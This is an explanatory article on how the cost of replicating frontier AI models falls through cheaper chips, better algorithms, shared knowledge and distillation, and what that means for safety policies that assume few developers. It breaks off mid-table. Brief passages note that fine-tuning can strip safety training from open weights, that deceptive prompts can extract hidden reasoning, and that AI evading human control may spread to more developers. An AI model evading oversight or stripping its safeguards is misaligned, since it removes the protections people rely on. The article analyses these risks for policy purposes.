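# Cheap replication of frontier AI and the safety measures that assume few developers

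## What does it mean to replicate a frontier model, and why does the number of developers matter for safety?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Matching an older model, by contrast, becomes less expensive over time. The same paper estimates that a developer in 2026 could spend single-digit millions of dollars to rebuild a model that had cost tens of millions to train in 2023.

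Both trends matter for safety because much of current policy is based on the expectation that only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems. If that holds, those companies can test the systems, monitor how people use them and hold them back when something looks wrong. Once many others can build an equivalent, the same precautions cover a smaller share of the danger. How much smaller depends on what counts as an equivalent and which danger a policy addresses.

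### How developers make a model, and who gets to use it

Today's models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers train a model by adjusting these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in stages. During pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network and corrects the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

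Everything after that is post-training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a large collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct sum or working code. Post-training needs less computing power and more human labour, and developers also use it to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this stage, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from size alone. This matters for copying because post-training is the stage that an outsider with a finished set of weights can redo.

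The developer then builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Some protections, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers, are separate software in the product, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

A model's weights are stored as files. The developer of a closed model keeps these files on its own servers, or on those of a host it has licensed, and outsiders send requests through an app or a programming interface. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through that interface without giving them the weights. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, run them and change them. Open-weight is a looser condition than open source. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and Meta's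 Llama models also carry restrictive licences. A developer can withdraw a closed model at any time, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Four things people call copying

The most direct way to copy a model is to steal its weights. A thief who gets the files has the model with all its abilities, but none of the developer's legal or commercial reasons to be careful with it. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

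Replication here means matching the measured behaviour of an earlier model by any route that doesn't use its weights, so stealing the weights doesn't count. The distinction matters because theft and replication have different costs and different remedies. Developers can make theft more expensive by improving their security, but the cost of replication depends on the general state of the technology and falls even if every developer guards its weights perfectly. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz argue that the leading companies' capabilities spread over time whether or not those companies share their models.

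Retraining from scratch is the most independent form of replication. A second developer gathers its own data and does its own pre-training and post-training. It needs chips, staff and money, but no cooperation from the first developer. The fall in cost from tens of millions to single-digit millions refers to this route, and *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model.

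Fine-tuning an open model is cheaper, because somebody else has already paid for the pre-training. It counts as replication when it brings the open model up to the measured behaviour of another model whose weights the copier never had. Downloading an open-weight model and running it doesn't count, because that model is the original. Fine-tuning can also undo an open model's safety training, which is a separate concern.

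The last route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, uses "adversarial" only for covert or indirect copying, which often breaks the teacher's terms of use. In the best-known case, described in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in an advisory against such campaigns. The news site CyberScoop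 reported that the agencies named companies including those three, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

American officials and companies often describe distillation as theft. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects that a distiller never breaks in to take weights or source code, and sees only the kind of answers any customer could get. Sokhansanj is mainly concerned with trade secret and computer fraud law, but the technical point holds however the courts rule, so distillation counts as replication. The practice is also common well beyond China. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another.

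A developer can combine these routes by taking an open base model, fine-tuning it on a closed model's outputs and adding its own reinforcement learning. Outsiders then can't say with much confidence which step accounts for the result. The three agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Sokhansanj doubts this, noting that Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, against 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, although DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. Neither position is secure, because counts of exchanges with one teacher model omit whatever the companies drew from other teachers and are a poor measure of how much the data improved the student model.

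The word "measured" matters in the definition of replication as matching "measured behaviour", because two models with the same test scores can differ in anything the tests left out. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, warned that distillation could let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A match usually means similar scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and Bengio and colleagues describe a persistent gap between how models do on tests and how they do in real work. Models with similar scores can also differ in safety training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a distiller may obtain a model's core abilities without the protections that came with them.

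### The few-actor assumption

The few-actor assumption is that the developers and hosts of a capability are few, known and reachable. Safety proposals that rely on this assumption rarely state it outright. It has three parts: somebody can list the capable developers, rules or agreements can reach them, and people use the models through the developers' servers.

Even listing the developers is difficult. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that legal thresholds based on company size may miss important developers, such as DeepSeek, and that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by a measure such as headcount. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the ability to develop AI spreads quickly to smaller actors whose practices a state will struggle even to see, so a general regime for all AI is probably out of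 reach for now and governing the frontier is the achievable goal. Open release makes the problem worse, even though it looks like transparency, because it is very hard to keep track of who has the capability once the weights are published, as *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) points out.

Being able to identify a developer does not give anyone power over it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which urges the leading laboratories to publish how they make decisions about the pace of development, concedes that an agreement among them would not bind other developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for licensing and oversight, had already raised this worry under the name "Proliferation Problem". It warned that a dangerous capability, once deployed, could soon be available to criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can control.

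*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, explains which safeguards depend on the condition about servers. Monitoring, automatic filters and bans on abusive users all require control over access, so a developer that publishes its weights can no longer apply them to every copy. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training when its weights are published, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

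The three conditions can fail separately. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, everyone knew who had made them and the company was subject to American law, but people could use the models without going through OpenAI. The Chinese companies listed in the September advisory are known, but Washington has little power over them. A foreign developer that keeps its models closed might watch its users as carefully as any American one, even though no agreement obliges it to. When a small group fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own machines, all three conditions fail. The number of developers is therefore only a rough guide to how hard oversight is. Ten companies with closed models in one country may be easier to oversee than two companies, one of which publishes its weights.

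Measures that depend on some or all of these conditions include staged release, usage monitoring, rules based on the computing power used in training, and dangerous-capability evaluations, along with the company thresholds tied to those evaluations. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can give serious help with severe harm.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether having more developers increases the danger also depends on what a policy is trying to prevent. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains this in her April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The essay responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts that the danger is real and is open to each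 of these tools as part of a broader strategy, but she rejects the aim of preventing access indefinitely.

Toner's argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most capable at the time. For example, a government may want to know how fast the leading laboratories are advancing, or to limit how many players can build the giant computing clusters that the best models need. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, whichever model has it. Toner's examples are the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. That level does not rise as the technology improves, so a model that reaches it still counts after better models exist.

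To show why the second kind is so hard to hold, Toner imagines that advances in nuclear technology keep reducing how much uranium a tactical bomb needs and how enriched it must be. At first, authorities could get by with monitoring large uranium stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective at the same time. AI has developed this way, though nuclear technology has not. Toner writes that often only a couple of years pass between a task needing a world-class computing cluster and the same task running on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop.

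The AI case is harder than the imaginary uranium case because any number of people can download one published set of weights, while each new bomb would still use up some uranium. It is easier in that an attacker who learns from a model how to make a pathogen still has to get laboratory equipment and materials. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) suggests controls on those inputs for this reason.

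A rough calculation shows how falling costs affect the two targets differently. Suppose that a frontier model cost $50 million to train in 2023 and that matching it costs $5 million in 2026. If the price of a frontier model grows 2.4 times a year, it rises about 14-fold over those three years, to nearly $700 million. An organisation with $10 million to spend could not afford the frontier model in 2023. In 2026 it can afford to match that model twice over, but its budget covers only about a seventieth of the price of a new frontier model, down from a fifth in 2023. A policy aimed at the frontier still doesn't need to cover this organisation, but a policy meant to keep the 2023 capability out of untrustworthy hands now has to account for it and everyone else who has $5 million.

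Heim and Pilz distinguish between the access effect, where a given level of performance needs less investment over time, and the performance effect, where a given investment buys more performance over time. Because the biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect too, they can stay ahead while more developers match their earlier results.

Forecasts of the number of models also depend on whether the threshold is fixed or moves with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2028. Counting only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far gives a median forecast of a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Computing power is an imperfect measure of ability because the same amount produces a more capable model each year, so the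 range of 103 to 306 probably understates how many models will pass any given level of ability.

Frontier capability may also come within reach of more developers. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model in which returns to scale diminish, the advantage of very large systems over modest ones shrinks, and actors with little capital can eventually reach frontier capability. The simple version of Heim and Pilz's argument assumes that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains and that nobody's spending changes. They add that leaders have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap, while a ceiling on useful performance would close it. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), spreading a training run across sites will probably help the leading companies get around limits on energy supply,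 but pooling many smaller owners' chips could also bring in new developers. The main question is whether extra computing power keeps producing abilities that matter. Small developers can catch up with the frontier only after it flattens, but a fixed capability spreads as soon as its price drops, which is already happening.

One reply to Toner is that the frontier matters most even for misuse, because defenders with the best models can beat attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this will work in some cases. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer, and treats this kind of defence as one way to use it. Heim and Pilz give the example of advanced models finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but caution that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker.

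Some dangers are harder to assign to either kind of target. Toner excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control from her argument, and is much less confident that society could adapt to it. Heim and Pilz, however, include evading human control among the dangerous capabilities that may appear first in the largest developers' models and then spread. If that ability arrives at some fixed level, careful oversight of the leading laboratories would address the first models that have it, but not later ones from other developers who can afford to build them.

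## Why does a capability get cheaper once someone has shown it is possible?

Four things make it cheaper to match an existing AI model. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more computation. Researchers find better algorithms and data, so reaching a given capability takes less computation. Knowledge of what worked spreads between laboratories, which spares later developers some trial and error. And a later developer can train its model on the answers of the model it wants to match. The last two are possible only after someone has reached the capability, while chips and algorithms would keep improving anyway.

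### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI tracks the price of computing by dividing the total peak performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023 by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. On that measure, performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, gives a doubling time of about two years from 2006 to 2021, so the recent pace is only slightly faster.

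Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The gain also depends on the buyer, so a small group or a Chinese company may see one far from the 49% average. In 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the older H100. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules for China, gave only a third as much per dollar as the H100. Google gets almost six times the H100's performance per dollar from one of its own chips, but Epoch AI prices that chip at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside customer would probably pay more.

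### Better algorithms and better data

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls each year. If a score that took 10²⁵ operations last year takes a quarter of that this year, the gain is 4x. These gains help leading developers as well as copiers. Bengio and colleagues point out that GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

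*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes estimates of the yearly gain that range from 3x to 60x. The low figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training alone by Ho and colleagues, and the high one from a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, who tracked how the smallest training run that reached a given benchmark score shrank over time among recent models. The weighted average of Scher's results is close to 60x a year, but the median is 16x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own views, lists Scher's overall guess as 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

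Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. It includes post-training improvements and any help later developers get from the earlier model, such as training data it generated. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to draw on. Replication depends on catch-up progress, so an estimate based on pre-training alone is probably too low.

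The high figures also have problems, because each trend line passes through only a few models and one unusual model can skew it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well on a fifth of the compute, probably because Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, warns against compounding this fivefold difference over twelve months, which would give a gain of 5¹²x a year, or about 244 million. The paper's main method gives 6x a year, and two alternatives give 10x and 20x. Later models may also owe part of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks.

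Epoch AI's post estimates that efficiency improves about 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Better model designs can hardly explain a gain that large. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the later model would be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not that different. The author attributes much of the gain to better data, including text written by stronger models.

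Another explanation is that some designs save more compute as training runs get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the saving from all the design changes since the LSTM exceeds 20,000x. Most of it comes from the switch to the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. That total is uncertain because the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of 10²³. If the finding holds, past rates of improvement are a poor guide to the cost of copying a current model, because a model that already uses the Transformer can't gain from the switch again.

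*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern from tests on a small version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any size together saved about 3.5x in compute, while published estimates for improvements that need a large run range from 10x to 50x. Laboratories with a lot of compute are therefore better placed to discover the most valuable methods. Once a method is public, others can use it without repeating the search, if their own runs are large enough to benefit.

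### What these gains do to the price

Multiplying the yearly gains from hardware and algorithms gives the price of matching a model t years after its developer trained it:

C(t) = C₀ / (h × a)ᵗ

C₀ is the cost of the original training run, h is the yearly gain in computing per dollar, and a is the yearly gain from algorithms and data. If h is 1.5 and a is about 2.7, the combined gain is 4x a year. A model that cost $100 million to train would then cost $25 million to match after one year, about $6.3 million after two and $1.6 million after three. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a fall of about 3.8x a year, close to the 4x rate above.

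The answer depends heavily on a. With h held at 1.49, the same $100 million model gives these prices:

| Yearly gain from algorithms (a) | Combined gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.0x | $34 million | $11 million | $3.8 million |
| 3x | 4.5x | $22 million | $5.0 million | $1.1 million |
| 10x | 15x | $6.7 million | $450,000 | $30,000 |
| 60x | 89x | $1.1 million | $12,500 | $140 |

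A gain of 60x can at most describe a short period after a breakthrough, when others pick up the easiest savings. If it continued, a $100 million model could eventually be matched for $140, which nobody should expect. Even the difference between a yearly gain of 3x and one of 10x changes the price after three years by a factor of 37.

These prices cover only the computing for the final training run. A newcomer also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final runs. Running the finished model also costs money, though *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running a model to get a given benchmark score has dropped 5x to 10x a year. The drop is about 3x a year when the paper includes only open models, to remove the effects of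 competition, and adjusts for cheaper hardware.

How many more actors can afford a capability depends on both its price and how budgets are distributed. Suppose five organisations can spend $100 million on a training run, and four times as many can meet the required budget each time it falls to a quarter. At a combined gain of 4x a year, 20 organisations can afford the run after one year, 80 after two and 320 after three. If the number only doubles each time, because few organisations have budgets just below the leaders', the figures are 10, 20 and 40. Both distributions are assumptions, and some organisations with enough money will lack the engineers or the interest. The wait for an organisation with a given budget doesn't depend on how other budgets are distributed. At 4x a year, an organisation with $10 million has to wait about 20 months, one with $1 million about 40 months, and one with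 $100,000 about five years.

### Why the frontier still gets more expensive

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe the same process in terms of what each developer can achieve. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer invests in compute:

p = f(i)

The function converts dollars to operations and operations to performance, and both conversions improve over time. The access effect lowers the investment i needed to reach a fixed performance p, and the performance effect raises the p that a fixed i can reach.

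Their illustration has three kinds of developer with constant budgets: a large company pushing the frontier, a smaller company that uses AI in its products, and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to train one, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has moved on to models that the others cannot train, and these may have further dangerous capabilities. Its lead would end if performance reached a level beyond which improvements were no longer useful, as happened with reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

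The performance effect is harder to measure than the access effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found a typical improvement of about 0.4 points a year on its own capability scale, but individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

In practice, the leaders' budgets are growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. That fits the 3.5x yearly growth in training costs, because chips also improve 1.49x a year, and together these raise compute 5.2x. Its cost estimates for single models, in 2023 dollars, rise from $2 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to $40 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and $500 million for Grok 4 in 2025. Total spending on compute, which includes experiments and serving customers, is far larger. Anthropic's rose from $433 million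 in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Epoch AI argued in an early 2025 essay that more efficient algorithms encourage developers to spend more on compute. Many commentators had predicted the opposite after DeepSeek's success. Better algorithms raise the performance that a developer can expect from a very large training run, which makes the run a better investment. Spending on AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. Epoch AI acknowledged that the trend could reverse if the market becomes saturated, as happened with ordinary computers, whose share of the economy grew until about 2000 and then shrank.

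At these growth rates, a developer with a fixed budget still reaches every level of effective computing power that the leaders reached, but with a growing delay. If chips and algorithms together improve 4x a year and the leaders also raise their spending 3.5x a year, the leaders' effective computing power grows 14x a year and the smaller developer's grows 4x. Each year, the smaller developer makes only slightly more than half a year of the leaders' progress, so it falls nearly six months further behind. To keep the delay constant, it would have to raise its own spending 3.5x a year as well.

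### Knowledge that spreads between laboratories

That calculation assumes every improvement in algorithms is available to everyone at once, but developers keep many of their methods secret. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of those details for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread when researchers talk to one another, change employers or work backwards from what is public.

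Sometimes the most useful thing a laboratory can learn is that an approach works, because it can then put its staff and compute into that approach and drop the alternatives. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew the outline of its design, but not the exact architecture, loss functions or training methods. Within seven months the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used about half the compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread in a similar way. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1 within months.

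Epoch AI doubts that learning from the leaders can make up for having a tenth of their compute. Even a rival that learned exactly how a leading model was made on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would advance in that time. The leaders also learn from others by reading open research and hiring from smaller laboratories. In one economic study, when firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rose by 2% to 3%. Other firms' research therefore helps, but a benefit of that size hardly makes up for a tenfold gap in compute.

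These are good reasons to doubt that a follower will overtake the leaders, but they matter much less for a fixed capability. For a developer copying last year's model, knowledge mostly saves the cost of the search, which the formula for C(t) leaves out.

### How distillation works

A developer who distills an earlier model uses its outputs as well as the ideas behind it. *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how developers use a stronger model at several points in training.

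The developer first chooses prompts to send to the teacher. If it wants a better coding model, it sends coding problems, and more of them in areas where its own model is weak. It then collects the answers and, where it can, the reasoning behind them, because a model can learn much more from a worked solution than from a final answer. Many American developers hide their models' full reasoning for this reason, although users can sometimes extract it with deceptive prompts. Next, the developer removes duplicates, errors and poor answers. It can use the teacher for this too, including on data from other sources.

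Training on the collected text works much like ordinary language-model training. The student receives a prompt and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how poor the predictions were:

L = −Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | cᵢ)

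Here yᵢ is the token the teacher generated at position i, cᵢ is the prompt plus the answer up to that point, and q is the student's probability. The loss is zero if the student assigns each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

A developer that can see the teacher's own probabilities, written p, can use a richer loss:

L = −Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v | cᵢ) log q(v | cᵢ)

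The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90% and Sydney 7%. Training on text alone usually gives the student just the word Canberra, while training on the probabilities also teaches it that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Lima. Averaged over enough sampled answers, the two losses push the student towards the same result, so a developer without the probabilities can partly make up for them by collecting more text. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can read its probabilities, but customers of a closed model usually get only text. Distillation originally meant training on the full probabilities, as Epoch AI notes, but most people now use the word for both methods.

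The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning. It takes a capable model to judge, for example, whether the student has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking any features. A developer that doesn't have such a model can rent somebody else's.

Learning from an existing model does not always save compute. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained small language models on a collection of books, either on the text alone or with one of three teacher models. The models with teachers needed less data, but in two of the three cases training took more compute overall because the teacher also had to process the text. A developer that buys answers from a closed model still pays for each one, but doesn't have to run the teacher on its own chips. CNAS sees this as a particular advantage for Chinese developers short of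 hardware.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and learns from the teacher's probabilities at each token. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compared this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek introduced. Across nine variants, no outside teacher passed on its ability compute-efficiently, and the students generally did worse than with GRPO. The only teacher that worked consistently was a version of the student already trained with GRPO. A stronger model is therefore not always a better teacher. The paper also found that students got closer to teachers whose most likely next tokens overlapped with their own from the start.

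### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could close the gap by distilling their models. It concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Savings can be much larger for a narrow set of skills. When smaller models were distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the apparent saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test.

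There is less evidence for broad abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. The other main example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones. Judging by how fast they run, they may have several times fewer parameters than the originals, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Using fewer tokens or fewer parameters reduces compute, but the estimate is very imprecise because neither reduction translates directly into a figure for the total saving.

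Distillation needs only a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. CNAS argues that Chinese companies wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it weren't helping them. That is a fair inference, but a several-fold saving would justify the effort, so their effort doesn't show that the effect is larger than Epoch AI thinks. CNAS explains that measuring the effect directly is impractical because someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have.

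Dividing C(t) by a further factor for distillation could also count the same gain twice, so the source of the value of a needs checking first. High estimates of catch-up progress probably already include some of the gain from distillation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the teacher's training compute. Such comparisons usually don't count the teacher's compute as part of the student's, so the reduction looks like progress in algorithms.

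A student model doesn't learn everything its teacher can do. Smaller students lose more of the teacher's abilities, and an Epoch AI author would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. OpenAI's mini models, for instance, tend to be weaker at recalling facts. To match the teacher's reasoning across many kinds of task, a copier probably still needs to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning, with the practice environments to support it.

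Distillation also helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI's 2025 essay describes its effect as mostly one of access, unlike the design changes in DeepSeek-V3, which also improve the largest models. Distillation requires a teacher model that outsiders can query, so a leading developer could limit it by keeping its strongest model for internal use or for a few chosen customers. Better chips and algorithms would still lower the cost of matching that model.

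## What have published replications cost, and what did they reproduce?

Several groups that rebuilt or imitated existing models have published their costs, which range from about $20 to several million dollars. The figures are hard to compare because some cover a whole training run and others cover only the last step.

### Seven years of rebuilding GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) puts the original training run at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips over 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling rebuilt the model the same year, before OpenAI had released the full version. Google donated the cloud computing, which *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) valued at about $50,000, slightly more than Karpathy's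 figure for the original. The students didn't know exactly how OpenAI had cleaned its training text, but their model predicted text about as well as the original on most test sets.

The price has since fallen about a thousandfold. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) summarises a rebuild by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that took 24 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $672. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reported that by October 2025 12 hours were enough, at a total of about $288 ($24 an hour). Karpathy needed 3.04 hours and $73 in January 2026, and the leaderboard for his *nanochat* code showed 2.02 hours and $48 in early March.

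Karpathy then had an AI agent search for improvements to the code, which cut the time to 1.80 hours, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Karpathy reported in a forum exchange that a second round reached 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 (achierius and karpathy, 2026).

The fall from $43,000 to $73 is about 2.5x a year, slower than the 4x in the earlier worked example. One likely reason is that GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so design changes that save more compute in larger runs have little effect on it. The recent pace is faster, with training time falling from 24 hours to about two between July 2024 and March 2026. The type of chip stayed the same, so almost all of that gain came from software and data. Switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix training text alone cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. However, the 2024 rebuild had not been fully tuned and was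 tested less thoroughly, so the twelvefold gain may be partly an artefact.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined where such savings come from by analysing a public contest to train the smallest version of GPT-2 as fast as possible (METR 2026). From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31x speedup. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for 6.7x, adapted techniques for 3.0x, and ideas invented during the contest for 1.6x, and these factors multiply. Most of the speedup therefore came from applying already published work.

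GPT-2's history gives the clearest record of how the price of a fixed capability falls, although nobody needs protection from the model itself today. Estimates of the total saving still disagree. METR cites one analysis that finds training 707 times faster on fixed hardware since 2019, and another that finds the cost about 75 times lower. The 2026 rebuilds also match GPT-2 only in a limited sense, because their target is an average score over 22 benchmarks. Karpathy likens talking to the resulting model to talking to a kindergartener.

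### Alpaca and the "false promise"

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (*Alpaca*, 2023). They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and prompted the OpenAI model to produce 52,000 more. Generating those examples cost less than $500, and three hours of fine-tuning on eight chips cost less than $100.

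Five of the authors then compared the two models' answers blind, preferring Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. The test covered single requests such as writing an email, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that it was small and not very diverse. They found that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For instance, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which has not been the capital since 1974.

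Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether such copies were as good as they looked. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They used two datasets, a broad one made up mostly of conversations users had posted online and a narrow one with about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. About 70 paid raters compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran the models on standard tests of knowledge and coding.

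The raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On the standard tests, though, models trained on the broad data did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. These are the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT got 31:

| Base model | No imitation | Broad imitation | Narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
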